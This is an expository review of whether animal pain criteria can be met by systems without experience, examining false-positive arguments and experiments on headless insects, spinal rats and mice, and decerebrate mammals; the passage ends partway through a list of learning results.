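# Whether Animal Pain Criteria Can Be Met by Systems Without Experience

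## Pain criteria and the argument from false positives

Pain criteria are features of an animal's body or behaviour that scientists use to judge whether it can feel pain. They matter most for animals whose brains look little like human ones, such as fish, crabs and octopuses. Researchers have published several lists of criteria since the early 1990s, and a review based on one list informed the British government's decision to extend its animal sentience bill to octopuses, crabs and their relatives. But some of these features also appear in systems that almost everyone assumes feel nothing, such as plants and spinal cords cut off from a brain. If those systems do feel nothing, an animal might show the same features and also feel nothing.

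### Nociception, pain and sentience

Nociception is the detection of harmful stimuli and the response to them. In animals it usually starts with nociceptors, sensory receptors that fire only when heat, pressure or a chemical is strong enough to threaten the tissue. Nociception can occur without any feeling. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, give the example of a person who touches a hot stove. The hand begins to pull back before the person feels pain, so the pain cannot have caused the movement.

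Pain is an unpleasant experience, typically caused by actual or threatened tissue damage. It has a sensory side (something is wrong with my finger) and an affective side (it feels awful). Doctors give morphine mainly to relieve the affective side, which also raises most of the ethical concern. The International Association for the Study of Pain revised its definition in 2020. According to an article in Physiology News, critics had complained that the older wording seemed to limit pain to humans who could describe it, which would exclude infants and animals.

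Debates about animal pain concern sentience in the narrow sense, which is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Some authors use the word more broadly, for any subjective experience, as Browning and Birch (2022) point out in *Animal sentience*. A creature can have some kinds of experience without others. For example, someone born unable to feel pain can still see, hear and enjoy a meal. For this reason, Mason and Lavery (2022) argue in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* that when a fish recognises itself in a mirror, this is evidence that it consciously sees and feels its own movements, but not that it feels pain.

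### Why scientists rely on markers

The best evidence that another person is in pain is that they say so. Other animals can't, so even for mammals scientists have to rely on their resemblance to humans. Other mammals have a neocortex, the six-layered outer sheet of the brain that researchers link most closely to human experience, and hardly any scientists doubt that they are sentient. Birds have a differently built structure with similar connections, and most scientists accept that they are sentient too. Fish have nothing that closely resembles a neocortex. The lineage of octopuses and crabs split from the human lineage more than 500 million years ago, and their brains lack even the basic division into forebrain, midbrain and hindbrain.

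An animal may feel pain even if it lacks the structures that mammals use to feel it. Octopuses can see, for example, although Birch and colleagues observe that their eyes are built very differently from those of mammals. So researchers look for markers, which are observable traits or behaviours that they take as evidence of pain or sentience. A criterion is a marker on a published list.

Another option is to define pain by what an experimenter can measure. The biologist Robert Elwood has proposed defining it as a non-reflexive response to a noxious stimulus that alters future behaviour. *Why Protect Decapod Crustaceans Used as Models in Biomedical Research* (Passantino, Elwood and Coluccio, 2021) presents this definition alongside the official one. Elwood's definition makes experiments much easier to interpret, but it does not mention feeling, so it leaves open whether an animal with "pain"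 in this sense feels anything.

### The eight criteria

In their report for the British government, Birch and colleagues started from seven criteria that a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics had published in 1991. They thought two of the behavioural criteria were far too easy to meet. One asked only for a response "functionally similar" to a human's, which could describe a reflex. The other counted an animal's reluctance to go through a procedure again. That reluctance may reflect only sensitisation, a heightened responsiveness after a stimulus, which occurs even in jellyfish and sea anemones, which have no central nervous system.

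Their replacement list has four criteria about the nervous system and four about behaviour. The examples below come from their report and from the reviews by Browning and Birch and by Passantino and colleagues.

1. The animal has nociceptors. Squid have nerve cells in their fins that respond only to a touch hard enough to damage tissue.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from different senses. Crabs and lobsters have structures called hemiellipsoid bodies, which researchers think do this.
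3. Nerve pathways connect the nociceptors to those regions. In fish they lead to the telencephalon, at the front of the brain.
4. Painkillers, anaesthetics, drugs for anxiety or depression, or the body's own chemicals change its response to harm in a way that fits relief from pain or distress. A glass prawn rubs and grooms an antenna that an experimenter has brushed with acid, and does so much less if the antenna has first had a local anesthetic.
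5. It makes motivational trade-offs, balancing a harm against a reward. Hermit crabs that receive electric shocks inside their shells are more likely to abandon a poor shell than a good one.
6. It protects itself flexibly, in a way that suggests it registers where on its body the harm is. A brown crab that has lost a claw will hold the other one over the wound when it meets an intact crab.
7. It learns to associate harm with something neutral, or learns new ways of avoiding harm. Shore crabs that had twice received a shock in one dark shelter tended to switch to another.
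8. It values a painkiller or anaesthetic when injured. Injured octopuses prefer a chamber that offers pain relief.

Birch and colleagues do not regard any of these criteria as proof. They give little weight to nociceptors alone but find the eighth criterion compelling by itself. Laboratory rats meet all eight, while jellyfish and sea anemones do not convincingly meet any. The team grades an animal group by how many criteria it meets with high confidence, and five or more count as "strong evidence". Schnell, Browning and colleagues tightened the seventh criterion in a 2026 update, *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*. It now excludes the simplest kind of conditioning, in which a single cue overlaps in time with the harm, because people may learn such pairings unconsciously.

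Sneddon, Elwood and colleagues (2014) proposed a longer list of 17 criteria in *Defining and assessing animal pain*, organised around two ideas. The first is that harmful events should affect the animal differently from harmless ones and change its later behaviour. The second is that they should shift its motivation, so that it makes different choices afterwards. Schnell and colleagues object that the longer list counts some evidence twice, since it has separate entries for taking a painkiller and for accepting a disadvantage to get one. They also note that a reflex could satisfy the entry for moving away from a harmful stimulus.

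Sneddon and colleagues wrote that their criteria could show "beyond a reasonable doubt" whether a species experiences pain. Birch and colleagues think no list of criteria can do this, since any set of signs could conceivably occur without feeling. In *Defining pain and painful sentience in animals*, a commentary on a later use of the 17 criteria, Walters (2018) also considers proof unattainable and asks for several lines of indirect evidence instead.

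### The argument in steps

It is one thing to say that signs could *conceivably* occur without feeling, and another to produce a case. A false positive is a case in which a system satisfies a marker but has no experience. The argument built on such cases is short:

1. Some particular system passes the marker.
2. That system has no experience.
3. So a system can pass the marker without having any experience.

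A paramecium, a single-celled organism, backs away from acid. If it feels nothing, then backing away from acid does not require feeling, and the same behaviour in a fish does not prove that the fish feels anything. In *Assessing tests of animal consciousness*, Dung (2022) credits the philosopher Elizabeth Irvine with pioneering this way of checking markers of feeling, and Mason and Lavery with developing it.

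The argument is valid, so whether it succeeds depends on its premises. The first premise is less straightforward than it looks, because whether a system passes a criterion depends on how the criterion is worded. Sea anemones, for example, can inhibit a reflex when another anemone is near, which could loosely be described as flexible behaviour. But the fifth criterion of Birch and colleagues requires centralised processing in which harm and reward share a common scale of value, and an inhibited reflex does not meet it. Many disputes about false positives are about whether the plant or robot did what the criterion describes or only something that looks like it.

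The second premise is always an assumption, because no instrument can detect the presence or absence of experience. Mason and Lavery concede that it is nearly as hard to be definitive about the absence of sentience as about its presence. Someone who is very sure of the marker can therefore reverse the argument and take the paramecium's behaviour as a reason to think that paramecia feel something. Few people would accept that conclusion, but logic alone does not rule it out. Rejecting it requires a prior judgement that paramecia are much less likely to have experience than the marker is to be a good test.

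Browning and Birch agree that a single cell's lack of a central nervous system seems to defeat any inference from its behaviour to pain, but they ask why it should when a fish's lack of a neocortex does not. Answering would require a "theory of defeaters", an account of which missing parts matter, and they think the science of consciousness is too immature to supply one without controversial assumptions. Dung responds by treating the second premise as a working assumption that can be revised. If one kind of supposedly unfeeling system kept passing tests that the others failed, researchers could reasonably begin to doubt that it was unfeeling.

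If both premises hold, the marker is not sufficient for experience, but it may still be evidence of it. Fever is not sufficient for malaria, yet it is still useful to a doctor diagnosing the disease. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is if the system is sentient than if it is not. To use invented figures, suppose that 90% of sentient species and 30% of non-sentient species would pass some test. The ratio is 3, so someone who began with even odds that a certain fish is sentient should move to odds of three to one, or 75%, on learning that it passes. If 90% of non-sentient species would also pass, the ratio is 1 and the result should not change anyone's estimate.

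A single false positive shows only that the percentage of non-sentient animals that would pass is above zero. Mason and Lavery go further when they move from finding that certain responses do not require sentience to concluding that they are not good indicators of it. That conclusion requires a reason to think non-sentient animals would pass *often*. For some markers, there is a fairly good one. If a length of spinal cord can produce a response without a brain, then a fish that felt nothing but had a working brain and spinal cord could presumably produce it easily. How far a false positive weakens a marker therefore depends on how simple the system is and how closely its behaviour matches the animal's.

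### S.P.U.D. subjects

Mason and Lavery, biologists at the University of Guelph in Canada, turned the argument into a general screening method. To find out which kinds of evidence could settle whether fish feel pain, they gathered published experiments on four kinds of subject, each of which they assume to lack experience: spines cut off from brains, plants and protozoa, unaware humans, and decerebrate mammals and birds. They call these "S.P.U.D. subjects", after the initials, and use the term "red herring" for any response that these subjects can produce.

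Treating the responses of a disconnected spinal cord as false positives assumes that an animal with a brain needs that brain to feel. Mason and Lavery support this with evidence that damage to the nervous system outside the brain does not impair consciousness in people, though they leave open whether some species without a brain might have evolved another way of feeling. Dung mentions patients with complete spinal cord injuries, who feel nothing in their legs although the legs still pull away from a harmful stimulus. This is good evidence about what the patient feels, but weaker evidence about the cord below the injury, because the cord has no way to report feeling.

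The list includes plants and protozoa (single-celled organisms such as paramecia) because they have no nervous system. Mason and Lavery assume that experience requires a nervous system, and describe this as the conventional view rather than a consensus.

A decerebrate animal has had its forebrain removed or disconnected, so that the brainstem and spinal cord control its behaviour. The assumption is that mammals and birds, having evolved a forebrain, cannot feel without it. Research guidelines treat such animals as free of pain and allow further surgery on them without anaesthetic. They do not allow this for decorticate animals, which have lost the cerebral cortex but keep deeper structures such as the thalamus. Some researchers reject the assumption that mammals and birds need a forebrain to feel. The neuroscientist Björn Merker has argued that the midbrain is enough for subjective experience,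 and some decerebrate animals keep much of their midbrain.

Unaware humans are people who are asleep, under anaesthetic or exposed to stimuli too faint or brief to notice, and patients with brain damage who respond to things they say they cannot see or feel. These are the only cases in which researchers can ask the subjects what they experienced. The answers are imperfect, since people may have been slightly aware or have forgotten an experience. Findings about sentient creatures that are temporarily unaware may also not apply to creatures that never feel anything. Still, Dung's discussion suggests that the human cases especially weaken the inference from an animal's behaviour to pain. That inference usually relies on the same behaviour in humans being caused by pain. If people sometimes produce the behaviour without awareness, the comparison no longer favours pain over an explanation that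 involves no experience.

Because the assumptions differ, one can be wrong even if the others are right. A response that occurs in all four kinds of subject is therefore much safer to treat as a false positive than one known only from, say, decerebrate rats. Dung is more confident that the shared responses are false positives, as are Mason and Lavery.

The red herrings include approach and withdrawal, apparently emotional reactions, changes in those reactions after painkillers or food deprivation, telling stimuli apart, learning that one event predicts another, and simple forms of learning from consequences. Several of the eight criteria rely on such responses. Mason and Lavery also count learning to approach a place where the animal has had pain relief, which is one way of meeting the eighth criterion. They do not cite a S.P.U.D. subject that has done this, but argue that it could be the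 same basic kind of learning that S.P.U.D. subjects show in other tasks. This is a weaker objection than an actual case would be.

Mason and Lavery see more promise in working memory, in learning arbitrary new actions, in methods that train animals to report their own internal states, and in abilities such as recalling particular past events, if researchers redesign the tests to involve good or bad feelings. They conclude that a sceptic could grant that a fish shows every response on the red-herring list and still maintain that it is "no more sentient than a potato". They are themselves unsure whether fish are sentient, and treat them as if they were as a precaution.

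## Learning experiments on spinal cords and headless insects

Since the early 1960s, physiologists have reported that insects without heads can learn to avoid harm, as can rats, cats and mice whose spinal cords no longer connect to their brains. Such learning is one of the eight criteria of Birch and colleagues, and probably one of the more persuasive, because an animal that changes its behaviour after an injury seems to have minded the injury. Critics showed that some of the physiologists' results could arise without any learning, and it took decades to work out which of them hold up.

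### Horridge's headless insects

Much of an insect's nervous system lies outside its head. A chain of ganglia, or clusters of nerve cells, runs along the underside of the body, and the ganglion in each segment controls that segment's legs. Horridge (1962), in *Learning of Leg Position by Headless Insects*, noted that some cockroaches and locusts can still walk without a head and right themselves when turned over. The details of a leg's position may never reach the brain, in which case any lasting change in how the insect holds the leg might have to happen in the ganglia.

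*Learning of leg position by the ventral nerve cord in headless insects* describes an experiment in which Horridge suspended a headless cockroach or locust and wired one leg to a stimulator. The stimulator shocked the leg at regular intervals whenever the foot hung below a set height. The insect received many shocks at first, but over about half an hour it held the leg up for longer and longer and received fewer.

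Shocks might raise a leg without any learning, for example by making the muscles tense. So Horridge connected a second headless insect, called a yoked control, in series with the first. It received the same shocks at the same moments, regardless of the position of its own foot. After 40 to 45 minutes, Horridge rewired the pair so that each insect received a shock only when its own leg dropped. The trained insects now received fewer shocks than their partners, especially at the start, before the partners could learn. The result was similar when he trained one leg and tested another on a different segment. Horridge concluded that the ganglia can associate a leg position with punishment.

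### The objection to the yoked design

Church and Lerner published a critique called *Does the headless roach learn to avoid?* in 1976. Willner explains the problem in *What does the headless cockroach remember?* (1978). In the yoked design, the shocks stop for both insects when the trained one lifts its leg, but the partner's leg lifts have no effect. Random differences in how the two respond to shock can therefore add up to a difference between the groups.

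*Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation* (Grau, Huie and colleagues, 2012) describes a "reactive model", a robot-like leg that lifts when it is shocked and keeps no record of why. An example with invented numbers shows how such a leg could seem to learn. Suppose a shock is given whenever the trained leg comes down, and each shock immediately lifts both the trained leg and a partner leg. Each leg then sinks after a random time between 5 and 15 seconds. About half the time the partner leg comes down first, and it stays down until the trained leg drops too. The partner leg would therefore be down for about a sixth of the session and the trained leg for almost none of it, although neither has learned anything.

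This simple version doesn't explain why Horridge's trained insects kept improving for half an hour, or why they did better at the retest. But Willner found a separate problem with the retest. He trained headless cockroaches for six minutes, waited for up to three hours, and trained them again. Those retested within about half an hour needed fewer shocks the second time, which looks like memory. However, a trained leg sinks back to its resting position slowly, so the insects retested early had an easier task because they began with the leg already high. Small differences in height matter a lot. In another of his experiments, raising the liquid that marked the criterion height by 3 millimetres increased the time that the leg spent in it from about 7 seconds a minute to about 25. Once Willner adjusted for where the leg started, the time since training made no significant difference.

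The yoked partners did worse than fresh insects for up to an hour after their shocks. Horridge had compared trained insects with these partners, so the partners' impairment and the trained leg's starting position would both have widened the difference he saw. His result with a leg on another segment is harder to explain by starting position, but an impairment that spread through the partner's nerve cord could have produced it.

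Willner also trained headless cockroaches to *lower* a leg. This counts against a purely mechanical explanation, since a shock normally makes the leg rise. But the insects did better with longer shocks, which also pushed the leg down. Fifteen minutes later, they relearned the task no faster than they had first learned it. They did seem to retain something for a shorter time. Insects that had just learned to lower the leg needed about 128 shocks to learn to lift it if Willner retrained them immediately, compared with 68 if they had a 15-minute break first. Willner concluded that it might be safest to keep an open mind about whether the headless cockroach learns at all.

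### Rats with severed spinal cords

Other researchers had reported that rats' spinal cords could learn a version of Horridge's task. James Grau, a psychologist at Texas A&M University, and his colleagues write that the field rejected this claim after Church and Lerner's critique, and that the standard view remained that such learning requires a brain. Grau returned to the question with a different measure.

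Experimenters first cut the rat's spinal cord at chest level, which disconnects the hind legs from the brain. After recovering, the rat rests in a tube with its hind legs hanging down. When an electrode on one paw touches salt water below, it completes a circuit, and a shock to a shin muscle makes the leg flex. A second, yoked rat receives the same shocks whatever its own leg is doing.

Instead of relying on the time that the leg spends in the water, Grau's group measures how long each lift lasts. For each minute of training they calculate

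lift duration = (60 − seconds in the water) ÷ (number of lifts + 1).

A leg that lifts eight times and spends 6 seconds in the water scores 6 seconds, while a leg that lifts once and spends 2 seconds in the water scores 29. Both stay mostly out of the water, but the first does so by lifting at every shock, as a leg would under the reactive model. That model does not predict longer lifts. If anything, it predicts that the trained leg will make shorter lifts than its partner, because the trained leg lifts more often.

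Grau, Barstow and Joynes (1998), in *Instrumental Learning Within the Spinal Cord*, found that the trained rats' lifts got longer, while those of the yoked rats did not. *Sparing of Descending Axons Rescues Interneuron Plasticity in the Lumbar Cord* (2016) reports a replication with eight rats in each group, in which the trained rats' lifts lasted 37 seconds on average. The effect depends on shock strength. With weak shocks the rats soon stopped responding, and with very strong ones the trained rats behaved just like the reactive model. So Church and Lerner's worry is justified, but only at some shock strengths.

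Timing matters even more. When Grau and colleagues delayed the start and end of each shock by a tenth of a second, the rats learned nothing. They also found that the start of the shock contributed more to learning than its end, so the cord seems to learn mainly from the shock that arrives as the leg drops, and less from the relief when the shock stops.

Later tests addressed the weakness in Horridge's comparison by adding rats that had never been shocked. *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* (Grau, Hudson and colleagues, 2024) reports that trained rats relearned the task faster than the unshocked rats learned it. Rats that had learned with one leg also learned faster with the other. Mason and Lavery cite this result in arguing that simple learning is a red herring.

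The location of the change is less clear. Grau and colleagues found that after half an hour of training, the leg stayed flexed even if they numbed the spinal cord, cut the nerve to the muscle, or removed the stretch of cord that supports the learning. Part of the change was at the junction between nerve and muscle, where training seemed to increase the number of receptors for acetylcholine, the chemical that makes the muscle contract. The rats did need the cord to learn, because numbing it beforehand prevented learning. But stimulating the nerve and muscle together also lengthened the lifts, without any input from the cord.

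Willner mentions a similar result from a 1965 experiment, in which cockroaches appeared to remember their training about equally well with and without the ganglion where the learning was thought to have occurred. A longer lift in the trained leg is therefore weaker evidence of memory in the spinal cord than it first appears. Faster learning in the other leg is better evidence, because a change in the trained leg's muscle can't explain it.

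### The deficit after uncontrollable shock

The yoked rats did not learn at all once they could control the shocks, though Grau's group had expected them to learn at a normal rate. Grau and colleagues found that six minutes of intermittent, uncontrollable shock was enough to block learning a day later, even if the shocks had gone to the opposite leg or the tail. A thesis from the same laboratory, *The role of BDNF in spinal learning*, reports that the deficit lasts up to 48 hours.

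This resembles learned helplessness, in which an intact animal that has received inescapable shocks later fails to escape shocks it could avoid. Psychologists have often used helplessness as an animal model of depression, so it is a bit surprising to find something like it in a few centimetres of spinal cord. In both spinal and intact rats, naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, temporarily removes the deficit, and an earlier session of controllable shock prevents it.

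Grau and his colleagues propose that uncontrollable shock overexcites the nociceptive circuits in the cord, which leaves them little capacity for further change. In support of this, an injection of capsaicin, the irritant in chilli peppers, also impairs learning. The effect matters for medicine too, because uncontrollable shock impairs the recovery of walking for more than six weeks in rats with bruised rather than severed cords, according to *Central nociceptive sensitization vs. spinal cord training*. As evidence about feeling, the learning deficit mostly counts against treating helplessness as a marker, because Grau's explanation does not involve despair. If crabs stopped learning after inescapable shocks, overexcited circuits would be a possible explanation for that too.

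### Cues, cats and mice

Spinal cords can also learn predictive relationships between events. In the experiments that Grau and colleagues review, researchers weakly stimulated one leg nerve in animals with severed spinal cords, then strongly stimulated another nerve. The weak stimulus came to produce a stronger flexion than it did in animals that received the two stimuli unpaired. The effect depended on the order of the stimuli and faded when researchers gave the weak stimulus alone.

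Grau and Joynes (2005), in *A Neural-Functionalist Approach to Learning*, recall that Grau attributed a related kind of learning to the forebrain until a student questioned this. In intact rats, a cue that predicts a shock makes the animal slower to flick its tail away from heat. The group tested rats with severed spinal cords, using a weak shock to the leg as the cue for a strong shock to the tail, and the cue had the same effect. They later found that the cord learned less about a cue if it had already received that cue alone many times, or if a more noticeable cue came with it. Psychologists had traditionally attributed both patterns to attention.

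Cats with severed spinal cords can recover the ability to step on a treadmill after weeks of practice with an experimenter supporting the body, and they adjust to changes in the treadmill's speed. Grau and colleagues presume that this practice reawakens an existing circuit rather than teaching the cat to step. The cat's response to obstacles is a better case for learning. If its paw keeps hitting something at the same point in its swing, the leg flexes more strongly each time, and keeps doing so for several steps after the experimenter removes the obstacle.

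Such after-effects are hard to establish. *Learning Without a Brain* describes an experiment by Heng and de Leon, who applied a resisting force to the legs of stepping spinal rats. If the cord had learned to allow for the force, the rats should have overcompensated when it stopped. Four of the ten did, but the other six tripped, which made it impossible to tell whether they had overcompensated too.

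The clearest recent evidence comes from a mouse study by Aya Takeoka's group, *Two inhibitory neuronal classes govern acquisition and recall of spinal sensorimotor adaptation* (Lavaud, Bichara and colleagues, Science, 2024). According to RIKEN, the Japanese research institute where Takeoka now works, the experiment paired a trained mouse with a control, and both had hind legs that dangled freely with no input from the brain. When the trained mouse's leg drooped too far, both mice received a shock. Within ten minutes, the trained mice were holding their legs up and the controls were not.

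The next day the researchers swapped the roles, so that shocks depended on the former control's leg. The originally trained mice still kept their legs up, although this no longer affected the shocks. In a separate test under the original conditions, trained mice reached the safe position faster than they had on the first day.

To find the neurons involved, the team tested six kinds of genetically modified mice, each with a different set of spinal neurons disabled. Mice failed to learn if certain neurons on the back side of the cord were disabled, particularly those that express the gene Ptf1a. Silencing these neurons on the second day did not affect what the mice had already learned. Recall depended on neurons on the belly side that express the gene En1. When the team silenced these the day after training, the mice behaved as if they had never been trained, and when the team excited them,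 the mice reached the safe position 80% faster.

A one-way yoke alone would not create an effect that lasts overnight, and it is hard to see why an effect of the yoke would depend on one class of neuron during training and another the next day. Given this study, it seems that a mammal's spinal cord can learn to keep a leg away from harm.

### Instrumental and operant learning

The cord's learning is quite limited, however. Mason and Lavery, following Grau's group, distinguish two ways of learning from consequences. In instrumental learning, which they define narrowly, the consequences change the form or timing of an innate response. In operant learning, the animal acquires a new action that is arbitrary, meaning that an experimenter could have trained any of a range of other actions instead, or trained the same action with a different reward or punishment.

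A shock to the shin muscle already makes a rat's leg flex, and training makes the flexion last longer, which is instrumental learning. To demonstrate operant learning, an experimenter would have to make the cord produce a movement that the shock does not provoke, and then show that other consequences could also train it. Willner's cockroaches came closest when they learned to lower a leg, but the longer shocks were pushing the leg down anyway. Mason and Lavery quote Grau's group as saying that "there is no evidence that spinal mechanisms can meet the criteria of operant learning", and that in vertebrates operant learning may require a brain.

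This doesn't show that cords can't do it. Mason and Lavery think nobody has really investigated the question, perhaps because an isolated cord produces so little spontaneous movement for an experimenter to shape.

The terms also cause confusion because many researchers use them interchangeably. *The negotiated equilibrium model of spinal cord function* (2018) calls Horridge's and Grau's experiments operant conditioning. *Operant conditioning of spinal reflexes* (Thompson and Wolpaw, 2014) uses the term for a different procedure, in which intact animals and people are trained to make a reflex larger or smaller. Jonathan Wolpaw's group rewarded monkeys with fruit juice for doing this, and the change persisted after the researchers cut the spinal cord. The monkeys' brains had learned the connection between reflex and juice, as *Metaplasticity and behavior* (2014) points out, and the cord only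 stored the result, so the persistence of the change doesn't show operant learning in the cord.

Grau and colleagues also warn against treating the distinction as sharp. Pressing a bar for food seems like an arbitrary action for a rat, but closer study shows that it builds on things rats already tend to do. If the difference is one of degree, the limits of spinal learning don't mark any obvious point at which feeling would have to begin.

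The spinal cord may not meet a strict reading of the seventh criterion of Birch and colleagues, which requires a neutral cue or a new way of avoiding harm. The cues were usually not neutral, since the weak stimulus already made the leg flex a little before training, and a longer flexion is hardly a new way of avoiding harm. None of these preparations did anything comparable to the shore crabs' switching of shelters. The cord's learning is also sensitive to a delay of a tenth of a second, so an animal that learned from harm arriving several seconds after its action would need some other mechanism. Stricter tests based on open-ended learning are meant to exploit gaps of this sort. The spinal experiments mainly weaken looser versions of the criterion, under which any lasting improvement in avoiding a shock would count.

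### Whether an isolated cord feels anything

Even under the looser criterion, the cord is a false positive only if it feels nothing, which most researchers assume. Grau and colleagues state that their rats perceive no pain, because the surgery has cut the fibres that carry sensation to the brain. RIKEN's account of the mouse study describes the cord as associating an "unpleasant feeling" with the leg's position, but the researchers observed the leg's movement, not a feeling.

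Reports from patients with complete spinal injuries are little help here, because they come from the brain. A patient would report feeling nothing in the leg whether or not the severed part of the cord had some dim experience of its own, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Grau's point about the severed fibres is little help for the same reason, since it concerns the rat's brain.

The better argument, which Mason and Lavery rely on, is based on the experience these patients keep. If losing contact with most of the spinal cord takes away sensation from the body but leaves the person as conscious as before, it is natural to conclude that experience depends on the brain. This doesn't rule out a second, separate experience in the severed cord, but one would want some positive reason to believe in it. The main candidate is that the cord learns, and does so using some of the same receptors as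 the brain.

That reason looks weak given what happens in the muscle. Grau and colleagues found that blocking NMDA receptors, which are important for memory in the brain, disrupted the learned response even when they applied the drug to the leg muscle. Stimulating nerve and muscle together also lengthened the leg lifts, even without the cord. Hardly anyone would attribute pain to a shin muscle. Someone who thinks the cord feels would have to point to something the cord does that the muscle doesn't, such as carrying learning over from one leg to the other. That position is coherent, but it assumes that this sort of learning indicates feeling, which is the point in dispute.

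The assumption is less certain for headless insects. The evidence about damage outside the brain comes from humans, and it may not apply to an animal whose ganglia control so much of its behaviour that it can walk without a head. Even an intact insect cannot report what it feels, so there is no report to compare with the headless insect's behaviour. Willner's results also leave it unclear whether the headless cockroach passes the test.

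## Pain-like behaviour in mammals and birds without a forebrain

Rats that have lost the forebrain still cry out and lick their wounds. An isolated spinal cord can't do either, though it can learn to keep a leg away from harm. Mammals and birds without a forebrain behave much more like an intact animal in pain than spinal cords or plants do, so if they feel nothing, they are stronger counterexamples to the pain criteria. But it is also less clear that they feel nothing, because some neuroscientists think the brainstem can produce feelings by itself.

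### What the surgery removes

In a mammal, the brainstem runs from the medulla, just above the spinal cord, through the pons to the midbrain. The forebrain lies beyond the midbrain and consists of the diencephalon, which includes the thalamus and hypothalamus, and the two cerebral hemispheres. The hemispheres have the cortex on the outside and structures such as the amygdala underneath.

A decerebrate rodent, as Mason and Lavery describe it, has lost all of this forebrain tissue but keeps its brainstem and cerebellum. Some surgeons also remove the superior colliculi, two bumps on the roof of the midbrain that help an animal turn towards sights and sounds. A decorticate rodent has lost the cortex but still has a thalamus. Researchers use "decerebrate" loosely. Some of the pigeons in this literature had lost only their cerebral hemispheres, while some of the cats had lost the midbrain as well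 as the forebrain.

In 1892 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz described a dog that had lived for about eighteen months after he removed most of its cerebral hemispheres. It walked, slept and woke, and it growled and snapped when someone handled it roughly, but it no longer seemed to recognise people. In 1904 Robert Woodworth and Charles Sherrington reported that decerebrate cats would snarl and turn the head when an experimenter stimulated a sensory nerve. They called these reactions "pseudaffective" reflexes because they looked like expressions of emotion. Philip Bard found in 1928 that cats without cerebral hemispheres had fits of hissing and clawing at the slightest provocation, and that these coordinated fits disappeared if he also removed the back of the hypothalamus. Physiologists called the fits "sham rage". Both names imply that the animal felt nothing, but none of these experiments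 tested whether it did.

### Woolf's decerebrate rats

In 1984 the neuroscientist Clifford Woolf published a study of how injury changes the flexion reflex in rats that he had decerebrated and kept alive. According to the passages that Mason and Lavery quote, the rats responded to a harmful stimulus by pulling the limb away, vocalising, turning to the injury and licking or biting it. They also attacked and made complex attempts to escape. When the stimulus stopped, they immediately went back to grooming or sitting passively, "as if nothing had happened". They didn't stay immobile, keep licking the injury or avoid the experimenter.

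Turning to an injury and licking it seems to satisfy Birch and colleagues' sixth criterion, flexible protection of the injured part of the body. Mason and Lavery conclude that similar behaviour in fish doesn't demonstrate pain. That seems right for what a fish does during the harmful stimulus, but less so for what it does later. A wounded brown crab holds its remaining claw over the wound when it meets an intact crab. It is adjusting its response to an earlier injury because of a new threat, which Woolf's rats did not do.

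Anatomy can explain why the rats stopped so abruptly. *Techniques for assessing knee joint pain in arthritis*, a review of methods used in rodents, distinguishes the calls a rat makes while an experimenter squeezes its knee from the calls that continue afterwards. The medulla organises the calls during the squeeze, while the limbic forebrain, including the amygdala, organises the later ones. A decerebrate rat has a medulla but no amygdala, so it should fall silent when the squeezing stops. This leaves open whether Woolf's rats felt no pain or felt pain that ended with the stimulus because they had no forebrain to prolong it.

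Decerebrate rats also seem able to tend an injury for some time, provided the tissue is still sending signals. In the formalin test, an experimenter injects a chemical irritant into a rat's paw, and an intact rat lifts, licks and bites the paw on and off for about an hour. *Neural mechanisms of pain and opioid analgesia in the formalin test*, a 1992 McGill University thesis, describes cutting the nervous system at successive levels to see which parts the rat needs for this response. The behavioural response was "complete within the brainstem". How long an animal tends a wound is therefore a safe marker only if the experimenter knows that the signals from the wound have stopped.

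### Morphine and hunger

The fourth criterion is whether painkillers change an animal's response to harm. Mason and Lavery report that morphine weakens the tail-withdrawal reflex in decerebrate rats, as it does in rats with severed spinal cords. They conclude that a painkiller's effect cannot distinguish pain from nociception.

But one of the experiments they cite also supports the opposite conclusion. Matthies and Franklin found in 1992 that decerebrate rats respond to formalin, and that morphine does not reduce this response. Morphine does reduce it in intact rats, but damage to the central part of the amygdala weakens the effect. Apparently, morphine can suppress a quick reflex by acting on the spinal cord or brainstem, but it requires the forebrain to reduce a rat's response to a lasting injury.

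This makes Mason and Lavery's conclusion look too broad. The decerebrate rats show that morphine could slow withdrawal from a harmful stimulus in a system without a forebrain. The formalin results don't show that it could also reduce such a system's pain-like behaviour over the hour after an injury. Finding that second effect in a fish would therefore be better evidence of pain than finding slower withdrawal. It still would not prove that the fish was in pain, since morphine might act on an unfeeling circuit, and the circuits of a fish differ from those of a rat.

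Decerebrate animals also respond to their own needs. Decerebrate rats show a stronger feeding response to sugar when hungry than when full. Quail chicks without cerebral hemispheres peck accurately at a moving grain, and experimenters described "contentment calls" when the chicks were warm and "distress calls" when they were cold.

The feeding result resembles a motivational trade-off, because the rat responds differently to the same sugar depending on how much it needs it. But the result doesn't meet the fifth criterion, which requires the animal to balance a harm against a reward. To meet it, a decerebrate rat would have to tolerate a stronger shock for sugar when it is hungrier, and Mason and Lavery cite no experiment showing this. They conclude that hunger's effect on a fish's reaction to harm is a red herring, but the rats' feeding is only indirect evidence for this.

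### Learning without a forebrain

Mason and Lavery describe a 1977 experiment on cats that had neither a midbrain nor a forebrain. The cats slowly learned to blink at a tone that predicted a shock and not at a second tone. When the experimenters swapped the tones, the cats learned the new arrangement.

The way blink conditioning works helps explain the cats' behaviour. The cerebellum receives signals from a tone through relays in the pons and signals from the harmful stimulus through relays in the medulla. Changes in the cerebellum then make the tone trigger a blink. All of these structures lie below the cut, and Mason and Lavery note that the cerebellum isn't involved in conscious experience. Even so, a cat that learns to associate a neutral tone with a shock meets the original wording of the seventh criterion.

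Decerebrate guinea pigs may even meet the stricter wording of Schnell and colleagues, because they can learn through trace conditioning, in which the cue ends before the harm begins. This is surprising because intact animals seem to use the forebrain for the task. Siegel, Taylor and colleagues (2015), in *Trace Eyeblink Conditioning in Mice*, trained mice with a gap of a quarter of a second between cue and harm. Three quarters of the mice learned, and the learning depended on part of the prefrontal cortex. The two species may differ, or an animal may have more than one way to bridge a short gap. If so, the reliance of intact mice on the cortex doesn't show that every animal that passes the task has something equivalent.

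Other animals in Mason and Lavery's review learned from the consequences of what they did:

- A rat on a slope with its head pointing downhill will normally turn to face uphill. Decerebrate rats learned to suppress this turn if it brought a shock to the tail, as intact rats do.
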